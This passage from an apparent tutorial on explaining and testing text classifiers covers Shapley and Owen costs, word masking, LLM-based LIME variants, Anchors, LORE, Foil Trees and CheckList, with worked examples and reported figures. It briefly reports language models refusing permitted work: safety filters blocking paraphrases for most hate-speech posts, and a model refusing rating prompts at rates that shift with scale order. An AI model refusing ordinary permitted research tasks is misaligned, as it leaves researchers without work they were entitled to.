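| Exact Shapley values | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Kernel SHAP | a sample of these, as large as the user chooses |
| LIME with default settings | 5,000 |
| Exact Owen values, balanced hierarchy | on the order of 20² = 400 |

At 100 texts per second, computing the exact Shapley values would take almost three hours, and computing the Owen values would take a few seconds. For 30 words, the Shapley values would take about four months and the Owen values about nine seconds.

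Another way to save queries is to train a second model to predict the explanations. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains a network to turn a classifier's embeddings into importance scores, so explaining a new sentence requires no altered texts. Its explanations agreed with LIME and SHAP more than 92% of the time on four classification tasks. But a black-box user doesn't have the classifier's embeddings, and agreement with LIME and SHAP is valuable only to the extent that their explanations are accurate.

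### What stands in for a missing word

The formula requires *v(S)*, but a text classifier has no natural output for a text with some of its words "absent", so someone has to decide what input to send it. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

The SHAP values in the toy example depend partly on the classifier's output for an empty text, which nobody would submit. That output, a probability of 0.5, is somewhat arbitrary because an empty text is neither positive nor negative. If it were 0.3 and everything else stayed the same, the value of "not" would rise from +0.25 to +0.35 and that of "bad" from −0.05 to +0.05, so "bad" would now count in favour of the positive prediction.

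The simplest way to hide a word is to delete it. This works with any callable, but the resulting text is often ungrammatical. Another option is to replace the word with a mask token, which keeps the other words in position. Some language models are trained on masked text, but a classifier built on one may not have had any further training with the token. For other models, the mask is an odd string. The third option is to have a language model write a fluent replacement.

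Broken text is a problem because a model's output for it may have little to do with what the model learned. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of someone who trains BERT, a widely used language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, and explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which was not in the training data. That output comes largely from the model's starting weights and training settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data, so these explanations mislead them even though the arithmetic is correct.

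Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured the models' accuracy. Higher accuracy suggested that the altered texts were closer to the model's training data. The two best methods were replacing tokens with the mask token and making the network ignore the removed tokens. The second requires access to the network's internals. For RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting tokens gave accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than the best method.

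Surprisingly, averaging over replacements from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. But accuracy is a poor measure of this method, because the replacements can change the correct label. If a language model replaces "terrible" with "wonderful", the review becomes positive, and a classifier that follows the new wording will be marked wrong. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fluent text was less like the classifiers' training data.

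Their own remedy was to train the classifiers on an extra copy of every example with at least half of its tokens removed. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. However, a user with only black-box access can't retrain the model, and an explanation of a retrained model doesn't explain the original.

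The experiment also casts doubt on a common test of explanations, which removes the highlighted words and measures how far the model's confidence drops. Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal lowered confidence most. The drop was smaller in the retrained models on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Some of the apparent success of explanations on ordinary models therefore seems to come from how those models respond to text with words missing.

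### Fluent replacements: LLiMe and LIME-LLM

Two recent versions of LIME use a language model to write the altered texts. One of them, *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025), uses the classifier's predictions to guide the language model so that its variants of the sentence cover all the categories. The variants can include words not in the original, which addresses one of LIME's main gaps. LLiMe also returns a set of edits that would influence the classifier's decision.

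A paraphrase may change the vocabulary, syntax and tone all at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the output. *LIME-LLM*, from January 2026, limits the changes by first choosing which words to keep and which to replace. The language model must leave the kept words exactly as they are. Each choice produces one new text. Half of the replacements should preserve the predicted category, and the other half should push the text towards a different one. The method uses only 20 altered texts per explanation and then fits a weighted sum, as LIME does.

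The LIME-LLM paper tested it on 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly: 50 film-review sentences, 50 hateful or offensive posts and 50 ungrammatical sentences. Each method was scored on how well it ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what random ranking would get. Integrated Gradients, included for comparison, is a white-box method.

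| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (partition explainer) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM did best on all three, but this test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A faithful explanation would lose points for revealing that a classifier relied on a silly clue. On a different measure, which penalizes highlighting too many words, SHAP beat LIME-LLM on sentiment by 0.455 to 0.425.

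The LIME results may not represent the standard tool either. The paper gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. If the researchers ran the text version at 0.75, nearly all the altered versions of a short sentence would have had weights close to zero.

LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate speech posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases. It was also slow, taking 11 hours for the 150 texts, compared with 58 minutes for LIME-LLM. Even LIME-LLM took about 23 seconds per explanation.

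The more basic problem with fluent text is that the explanation then describes the language model as well as the classifier. Suppose a classifier responds only to the word "York", and the text contains "New York". With deletion, "York" gets all the credit and "New" gets none. But a language model given "New" followed by a gap will probably fill in "York", so keeping either word has the same effect as keeping both. If it fills in some other city when both are missing, each word gets half the credit. "New" has no effect on the classifier and gets credit only because the language model predicts "York" after it.

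Some researchers would defend this result because it respects the way words occur together. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by averaging over the likely values of the missing features, given the ones that remain. But the result then depends on both the classifier and the language, so deleting words would be a better way to find out which ones the classifier uses.

LIME-LLM's scores can depend heavily on the language model that writes the replacements. With the same classifier, it scored 0.681 on sentiment using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 using GPT-4.1. On grammar, it scored 0.544 using Gemini 3 Flash, no better than SHAP. The method deliberately replaces words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and forbids synonyms for them, because swapping "terrible" for "poor" would hide the word's effect. These precautions are sensible, but they build in assumptions about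 which words matter before anyone has queried the classifier.

Nguyen (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, found a related fault in language models that rewrite texts to change a classifier's answer. The models rely on their own knowledge instead of faithfully following the classifier. They may therefore be least useful for classifiers that behave unusually, which most need explaining. A reasonable precaution is to compute the explanation with both deletion and fluent replacement, and to distrust any word whose value changes sign between the two.

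### How stable are SHAP explanations?

Shapley values vary between runs when they are estimated from a sample rather than computed exactly. Different methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, tested whether SHAP explanations are similar for similar texts. They computed the cosine similarity between the SHAP values of texts with the same label, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. For BERT on film-review sentences, the average was 0.110, and it fell to 0.095 after they replaced about 20% of the words with synonyms. RoBERTa's average fell from 0.200 to 0.179. The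 average for DistilBERT, a smaller model, was close to zero both times.

These figures are weak evidence about stability, because the texts in a pair share a label but not necessarily any words. "A moving story" and "wonderfully acted" are both positive, but there is no reason why their explanations should match. The study also compared reworded sentences with one another rather than with their originals, so the fall from 0.110 to 0.095 doesn't measure how much a synonym changes an explanation.

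The study also allowed only 100 queries per text, which is very few for the full-length film reviews in its data. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that noise from the explainer affects their score. A more direct test would be to explain the same text several times with different random seeds, then change one word to a synonym and check whether the explanation changes more than it did between seeds.

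### Explanations that people can't read

Correct values don't help readers who can't read the chart. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* examined SHAP and LIME charts for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are written from right to left. Both tools pass their labels to Matplotlib, a general plotting library that until recently drew these languages' letters in the wrong order and failed to join letters that should connect. The underlying numbers were unaffected.

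The researchers rendered 200 words per language as chart labels, had text-recognition software read them, and counted the wrong characters. With Matplotlib 3.10.8, the error rate was 82% for Arabic, 84% for Persian and Hebrew, and 98% for Urdu. A content moderator checking why a classifier flagged an Urdu post would have seen a chart with unreadable labels.

Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixed most of this. The error rate fell to about 1% for Arabic and Persian, 15% for Hebrew and 34% for Urdu. The recognition software makes about as many errors on correctly drawn Hebrew and Urdu text. The charts still run from left to right, and nobody has yet tested them with native readers.

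The update also created a new fault. Many programmers had worked around the old problem by reversing and joining the letters themselves before plotting. This had worked well for Arabic and Persian, but the new version reverses the letters a second time, which pushes the error rate above 80% in all four languages. The program gives no error message, so someone who reads the language has to check the chart.

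## Anchors and local trees: explaining a prediction by a rule

Unlike word scores, a rule can show directly that two words act together, as in "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed such rules as explanations in *Anchors* (2018), two years after they introduced LIME. In the same year, other researchers derived rules by fitting small decision trees to a model's predictions near one input. Both approaches can use labels alone, so they work even when a model's owner withholds the probabilities.

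### Precision and coverage

An anchor is a set of words that, if kept, almost always preserves the predicted label when the rest of the text changes. To test a candidate set, the tool makes copies of the text, randomly changes words outside the set, and runs the model on each copy. The set's precision is the share of these copies that get the original label. Its coverage is the share of copies that would still contain the whole set if the tool could also randomly change the words in the set.

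Ribeiro and colleagues look for the set with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. Adding a word to a set can only lower its coverage, so for text this is usually the shortest set that is precise enough. A regressor has no label to preserve, so the definition must be adapted to explain a score.

Suppose the toy classifier labels a text "positive" when the probability is above 0.5, and we want to know why it labels "not bad" positive. We keep or remove each word outside the candidate set with equal probability.

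| Words kept | Possible copies | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (empty), not, bad, not bad | 0.25 | 1 |
| not | not, not bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bad | bad, not bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not, bad | not bad | 1 | 0.25 |

Only "not" and "bad" together reach 0.95, so the pair is the anchor. This shows that the prediction depends on "bad", which LIME and SHAP scored at only −0.05.

Anchors can also distinguish between models that SHAP cannot. The spam filter that requires "claim", "your" and "prize" gets the same Shapley values as a filter that adds 1/3 to its score for each word. But the first filter's anchor contains all three words. With a threshold of 0.5, the second filter needs only two of the words to flag a message, so any two form an anchor.

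A rule, however, does not show the size or direction of each word's effect. For example, the anchor for "not bad" does not show that "bad" on its own lowers the probability to 0.1.

The rule may also fail on texts that seem to satisfy it. "The plot was not funny and the acting was bad" contains both "not" and "bad", but a tool explaining "This movie is not bad" would never test such a sentence, because it leaves the words it keeps in their original positions. The 95% precision applies to altered copies of one text, so applying the rule to other texts is extrapolation.

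The toy text "bad" is an extreme example. Its only copies are "bad" and the empty text, both negative, so the shortest rule contains no words. According to *Anchors*, part of the documentation for the open-source explanation library Alibi, an empty anchor means the prediction holds with high probability whatever the perturbations. That is true of deletions here, but adding "not" would reverse the label.

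### Searching without trying every set

Testing every possible set of words would take too many queries, so the method builds anchors one word at a time. It starts with the empty rule, tries adding each word, keeps the most precise candidates and extends those. Each candidate's precision must be estimated from queries, and dividing the queries equally would waste most of them on candidates with little chance of being kept.

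Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate set corresponds to a machine, and each query gives a reward of 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. At each step, it samples once from the candidate with the highest average and once from whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. It stops when the second candidate's upper limit is no more than a small tolerance above the first's lower limit. If "great" has preserved the label in 19 of 20 copies and "menu" in 6 of 20, there is little reason to keep testing "menu".

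The tool then draws samples for the winning candidate until it can determine, at a set confidence level, whether the candidate's precision is above or below 0.95. If it is below, the search adds another word. The full method uses a beam search, which keeps the best ten candidates each round, because keeping only one would make an early mistake permanent. The original settings use a tolerance of 0.1 and a confidence level of 95%.

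The search can still be slow. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) timed both anchors and LIME on IMDB film reviews. An anchor took 34 seconds on average, and a LIME explanation took 0.7 seconds. The standard deviation for anchors was 165 seconds, so some reviews took far longer than the average. *MAnchors* (2025) tries to speed up the search by storing rules from earlier explanations and adapting them to new inputs.

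### The released code changes words differently

In the original paper, the tool replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech, so the altered sentences stay fairly coherent. By default, the released code instead replaces words with the string "UNK", for "unknown", as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *A Sea of Words*. The code offers replacements from BERT as an option, but not the paper's procedure.

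For a model that only counts known words, replacing a word with "UNK" has the same effect as deleting it. For a neural network that processes the whole sentence, it raises the same problem as masking does for SHAP. Alibi can replace words with "UNK", similar words or a language model's suggestions, so a user can compute the anchor with more than one method and see whether it changes.

Coverage can also be defined in different ways. Lopardo and colleagues show a restaurant review whose anchor is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. They describe coverage as the share of reviews in the dataset that contain all four words. In Alibi, it is the share of altered copies to which the rule applies. If each word is kept with probability 1/2, a rule with *k* words has a coverage of about 1/2ᵏ, which depends only on the rule's length. Measuring how often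 a rule applies in practice requires counting the real texts that satisfy it.

### What anchors select in simple models

Lopardo and colleagues analysed Anchors on models simple enough that the important words are known. They proved that the released code's sampling is equivalent to flipping a coin independently for each word outside the candidate set. They then studied an idealised version that checks every candidate set, finds the shortest ones that are precise enough, and picks the most precise of those.

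This version never selects a word that the model doesn't use. The released code sometimes does, because it estimates precision and uses an approximate search. Good estimates require a manageable number of samples, whereas the bound for LIME is impractically large. For a 20-word text, the theorem implies that about 3,500 altered copies per candidate set would put every estimate within 0.05 of the true precision, with 95% confidence.

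Repeating a word can remove it from the explanation. Suppose a model returns "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good", and the candidate anchor is "good" alone. Unlike LIME, Anchors flips a separate coin for each occurrence of a word. If "very" occurs *m* times, the chance that every copy disappears is 1/2ᵐ, so

precision of "good" = 1 − 1/2ᵐ

With four occurrences of "very", this is 0.9375, which is too low, so the anchor is "very" and "good". With five, it is 0.969, and the anchor no longer includes "very", even though the model depends on the word just as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this with the released code by adding one more "very" to "Food is very very very very good!"

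Their result for linear classifiers is more reassuring. Call a word's coefficient multiplied by its rarity score (the IDF part of TF-IDF) its weight. The idealised method uses only words with positive weights and adds them from the largest down until the precision is high enough. This follows from an approximation that works well for long texts. The classifier's total is a sum of many coin flips, so it roughly follows a bell curve, and

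precision ≈ Φ(average total / standard deviation of the total)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Keeping a word with a large positive weight raises the average and removes one source of variation.

For example, suppose one word has a weight of 4, eight have a weight of 1, eight have a weight of −1, and a total above zero means "positive". With nothing kept, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.83, so the precision is about 0.76. Keeping the strong word raises the average to 4 and lowers the standard deviation to 2, so the precision rises to about 0.98. The exact values are 0.68 and 0.96, so the approximation is rough for such a short text, but the strong word is enough by itself in both calculations.

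The released code only partly matches this prediction. Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic models on three sets of reviews and compared each anchor with an equally long list of the words with the largest weights. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. The overlap averaged 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. On texts where the model's probability was below 0.75, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59.

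Their explanation is that when a model is very confident, many small sets of words preserve the label, and the code picks among them more or less at random. The anchor for such a prediction may therefore be one of dozens that would have done equally well. Running the tool several times would show this, but a user who sees only one anchor can't tell.

The same ranking partly carries over to neural networks if we replace the coefficients with gradients. Lopardo and colleagues tested networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers and found average overlaps between 0.45 and 0.76, mostly higher for less confident predictions. They suggest that anyone with access to the gradients could get similar explanations much faster. But this finding is experimental, and the networks took TF-IDF values as input rather than words in order, so it may not hold for models like BERT.

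### Enough for the prediction, but not all that matters

An anchor is a set of words sufficient for the label, so it may leave out words that LIME would highlight. Lopardo and Garreau tested a classifier that returns "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives weight to each. Anchors returns only "good", as it would for a classifier that ignored the other two words.

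Which answer is better depends on the question. A moderator who wants to know what was enough to trigger a filter needs only "good". A developer looking for every rule in the filter would miss one from that answer alone, and deleting "good" from the review would leave its label positive.

Lopardo and Garreau also tested how well Anchors and LIME find a logistic model's most important words, and LIME did better. Anchors isn't designed to rank words, as the two researchers acknowledge, so the comparison mainly shows that highlighted words mean different things in the two tools.

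### Do people predict better with rules?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They saw one or two explanations and then predicted the model's answers to new cases, or chose "I don't know". Two tasks used tables of personal data, and two used questions about a photograph.

On the income data, students who had seen one anchor made a prediction in 43% of cases and were right every time. With one LIME explanation, they made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. LIME users gave more correct answers overall, about 61% compared with 43%, but they were also confidently wrong in about 28% of cases. Anchors would be the better choice where a wrong guess would do serious harm. On data about reoffending, about 98% of the predictions students made after one explanation were right with either method.

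For one picture in the photograph task, the word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog". The system gave this answer even to the meaningless question "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" A short anchor like this is easy to understand and exposes an obvious fault in the system.

None of these tasks was text classification, where there are many more features and a particular combination of words rarely recurs. Anchors was also one of the methods that brought no significant gain on text in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

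### Long rules and narrow rules

Predictions near a model's decision boundary tend to produce long anchors, because almost any change could flip the label. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model put in the higher income group with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor had nine conditions, including ones on country, race, sex, age, education and occupation, and the data had only twelve features. The anchor shows little except that the prediction was fragile. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME might be more useful in such cases.

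Even ordinary anchors can cover very few cases. In simulations on three tabular datasets, a single anchor applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of new cases on average, depending on the data and model. Showing several anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible increases coverage. For one model on the reoffending data, one random anchor covered 4.8% of cases, while ten anchors chosen this way covered about half.

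Anchors also have a theoretical limit. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on new cases that the prediction alone allows. They proved for tabular data that anchors are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Intuitively, a rule with 97% precision allows exceptions, and a complex enough tree can put them anywhere. A user who knows nothing about the model's complexity therefore has no guarantee about its prediction on the next text.

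### LORE: a rule and the ways to break it

An anchor does not directly show what would have changed the decision, but LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) does. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) fit a decision tree near the case being explained. From the tree they extract a rule for the decision and counterfactual rules, which describe small changes that would reverse it.

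A tree needs examples of both labels, and random changes may produce hardly any of one. LORE therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with copies of the original case, mixes and mutates their features, and keeps the best for the next round. It runs the algorithm once for each label and scores each candidate *z* by

score = [1 if *z* has the wanted label] + (1 − distance from the original) − [1 if *z* is identical to the original]

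The highest scores go to close variants with the wanted label. In their tests, Guidotti and colleagues generated 1,000 neighbours over ten rounds.

For the toy text "not bad", the tree might first check for "not" and then for "bad". The path to the original gives the rule:

"not" present and "bad" present → positive

Two other paths lead to "negative", one where "not" is absent and one where "not" is present but "bad" is absent. LORE keeps the paths that break the fewest of the original's conditions. Each path breaks one, so LORE adds to its explanation that removing either word would make the text negative. Unlike the anchor, this explanation shows explicitly how to change the label.

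LORE's rules were also more stable than anchors. Guidotti and colleagues ran both methods ten times per case and compared the features in the rules. For a support vector machine on German credit data, the average overlap was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors, although the two were nearly equal for the same kind of model on COMPAS data.

The counterfactual rules were much less reliable than the tree's overall fidelity suggests. The tree matched the model almost perfectly on the generated neighbours, with a score of 0.993. But when Guidotti and colleagues changed cases as the counterfactual rules suggested, the model gave the predicted new label only 59% of the time. Anyone given a counterfactual rule should run the model on the changed case before relying on the rule.

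These experiments all used tabular data, and Guidotti and colleagues left text for future work. *Generic explainability architecture for text machine learning models* (Robeer, 2021) describes a software library that includes a local tree for text, based on LORE, and a method that extracts a few rules for each label. Explabox, an audit toolkit, offers both. Treating words as present or absent makes LORE easy to apply to text, but removing a word is only one way to change a text. The 59% figure may be higher or lower for text.

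Counterfactual methods search for an edited text that changes the label, instead of producing a rule. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five such methods on a BERT classifier. Established methods that substitute words using the model's internals were effective at changing the label, while newer ones based on language models stood out for producing natural sentences.

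### Foil Trees: why this label and not that one?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in philosophy and psychology, calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank some water. "Because he was thirsty" explains why he drank rather than not drinking, but it doesn't explain why he chose water over tea.

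*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) explains a prediction from a classifier with several labels by contrasting it with a foil, which is either the label the user asks about or the model's second most likely one. The method generates examples near the original, labels them with the model, and trains a decision tree to separate the foil from every other label, giving closer examples more weight. It then finds the original's leaf (the end point of its path through the tree) and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil. The explanation consists of the conditions on the path to the foil leaf that aren't on the original's path.

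Suppose a company's classifier sends the message "I want a refund because my parcel was late" to the delivery department, and the customer asks why it didn't go to returns. A small tree might contain these two paths:

- "refund" present, "late" present → not returns
- "refund" present, "late" absent → returns

The paths share the condition on "refund", so it doesn't explain why the message went to delivery instead of returns. The message would have gone to returns if "late" had been absent. A list of word scores for "delivery" might include "parcel" and "late" without showing which word made the difference between the two departments.

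With two labels, the foil is always the other label, so naming it adds no information. With more than two, the choice of foil matters a great deal, and the second most likely label may not be the one the user had in mind. The method also isn't symmetrical, because it trains a tree to recognise the foil, which is B when the user asks why A and not B, and A when the user asks the reverse.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on three small tabular datasets with four kinds of model. The explanations had 1.33 conditions on average, and the trees matched the models with an average score of 0.93. In some cases on the diabetes data, the method found no difference between fact and foil, so it gave no explanation. The nearest leaf can also cover few examples or often be wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suggested favouring more accurate leaves, though this makes explanations longer.

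The published example suggests how easily a mistake in a short rule can go unnoticed. According to its explanation, a *setosa* iris would have been a *versicolor* if its petals had been narrower. But *setosa* has the narrower petals, so the two names were probably swapped. Querying the model once with a narrower petal would have exposed the error.

A contrastive explanation can also compare two models. *Contrastive Explanations of Text Classifiers as a Service*, by Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues, presents ContrXT, which represents the logic of two trained text classifiers symbolically and describes the differences in ordinary language. This is useful after retraining, when a team may want to know which rules the new version has gained or lost rather than why it labelled a particular message as it did.

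## CheckList: testing a text model by its behaviour

LIME, SHAP and anchors explain a prediction by identifying the words behind it. In a behavioural test, the tester instead decides in advance what the model should do with certain texts, runs the model on them and counts the failures. This requires only a callable, and the result is a failure rate rather than an explanation. Software engineers have long tested programs this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the practice to text models with CheckList, a method and open-source tool.

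CheckList was a response to a weakness of ordinary accuracy scores. Developers usually measure accuracy on texts from the same collection as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test, as it did for the religion classifier in the LIME experiments. A single score also doesn't show which kinds of text the model gets wrong.

### The three test types

A **minimum functionality test** is a set of short, simple texts with known labels. For example, "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral, and the model fails if it returns "negative".

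An **invariance test** changes a text in a way that should not affect the model's prediction. For example, replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet about someone missing a plane in San Jose should not change the predicted sentiment. In CheckList's original experiments, the model failed if its label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. The second condition avoids counting failures where the prediction was so close to the decision boundary that a tiny shift flipped it.

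A **directional expectation test** changes a text in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the tweet more positive, so the model fails the test if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.

Invariance and directional tests also work for regressors. For example, someone testing an essay-grading model could require that changing the student's name never moves the grade by more than one point.

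These two types of test compare two outputs, so they don't need labelled data, and a tester can run them on any collection of real texts. But as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out, they don't check whether either output is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every text "neutral" passes every invariance test.

### The grid and the templates

CheckList arranges tests in a grid, with the three test types as columns and linguistic capabilities as rows. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (such as synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (which person "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The grid mainly helps people think of tests. For example, a tester who has written only minimum functionality tests for named entities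 will see that the invariance cell in that row is empty.

Testers write templates with slots, such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", to produce many sentences at once. With three negations, four positive verbs and five nouns, this template produces 60 sentences, all of them negative. The variety is useful because a model may classify "I didn't love the food" correctly but get "I can't say I love the food" wrong. CheckList can also use a language model to generate words for a slot. For "I really ___ the flight", it generates "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative lists.

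### What the first tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results when they tested again in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film-review sentences. The table gives some of the failure rates as percentages.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
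|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Change over time: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Invariance: replace a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Invariance: add a random link or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
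| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

This was hard to see from the ordinary accuracy scores. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film-review test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the simple sentences with a negation at the end.

The results on the other tasks were similarly surprising. BERT and RoBERTa had beaten human accuracy at detecting duplicate questions from the website Quora. But BERT treated pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" as duplicates 98.0% of the time, and RoBERTa did so 34.4% of the time. In a reading task, a larger BERT model had to identify the doctor from texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is". It wrongly picked the man in 89.1% of cases, but when the woman was the one who was not a doctor, it was wrong in only 3.2%.

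These failure rates are now out of date. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran sentiment tests built from human-written templates on newer language models. GPT-3.5 failed 1.9% of them and GPT-4o 2.2%, although the larger of two Llama 3 models still failed 18.0%.

### Do testers find more faults with CheckList?

Microsoft's sentiment team already had tests for negation and emojis and had spent years fixing faults that customers reported. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20, with the researchers' help. It still found many faults it had not known about. Some of its ideas were also new to the researchers, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implicit negation like "I wish it was good".

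Ribeiro and colleagues then ran a controlled study with 18 people who had at least intermediate experience in natural language processing. Each had two hours to test the BERT model that detects duplicate questions, using only minimum functionality tests. Six worked without help, six got the list of capabilities, and six got the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
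|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of capabilities, which is easy to copy. With the template tools, participants produced about 40 times as many cases but found less than one extra fault per person, a difference well within the variation between participants. The participants judged which faults were worth fixing, but the totals were nearly identical when a new person rated the faults.

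Ribeiro and colleagues won the best-paper award for this work at ACL 2020, a leading conference on language processing. Explabox, the audit toolkit that offers LORE for text, includes the same kinds of tests.

### Working through an invariance test

Suppose we want to check that a sentiment classifier ignores people's names. We write 25 templates, such as "{NAME} was slow to answer my email", and fill each one with 20 pairs of names. This gives 500 pairs of sentences, or 1,000 queries. In 40 pairs, the label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1, so

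failure rate = 40/500 = 8%

If the 500 pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 5.6% to 10.4%.

But pairs from the same template differ only in the names, so they are not independent. If all 40 failures came from two templates that failed for every pair of names, the evidence is closer to 2 failures in 25 than to 40 in 500. The failure rate is still 8%, but the exact 95% interval for 2 out of 25 runs from 1% to 26%. Adding more names would hardly narrow it, so we would need to write more templates.

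Real tests have this problem too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates* (2024) tested classifiers that detect reports of drug side effects, and in nearly all the tests the results varied from template to template. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) used 3,822 test items that came from only 42 questions, so its analysis also counted the results by question, and the main finding held.

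Models that generate text can also give different answers to the same input. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 99,099 failed tests nine more times each, and only 28% failed every time. Running each test several times shows which failures are consistent.

### What a pass shows

Passing a test shows only that the model behaved as expected on the sentences in that test. All three commercial services labelled sentences like "I am a black woman." as neutral, whichever group the sentence named. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". BERT failed them, always returning "negative" for "black", "gay", "lesbian" and "atheist", and "positive" for "Asian" and "straight". A set of tests can also miss a rare failure because none of its sentences triggers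 it.

Passing an invariance or directional test is even weaker evidence. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using datasets with known answers. In about 27% of cases, the model passed even though its answer to the original text was wrong.

**Wording can change the result.** *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) made small changes to templates that kept their meaning, and the measured bias moved in different directions on four tasks. In an example from *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025), replacing "he" with "she" in a sentence about someone who "immersed himself in coding" revealed no bias in a sentiment model, but the same replacement did reveal bias when the sentence began "Immersed in coding". *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports a similar problem in a recent model, GPT-6 Luna, which refused 10% of the time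 when asked to rate how intelligent people in various places are, and 61% of the time when the rating scale was reversed.

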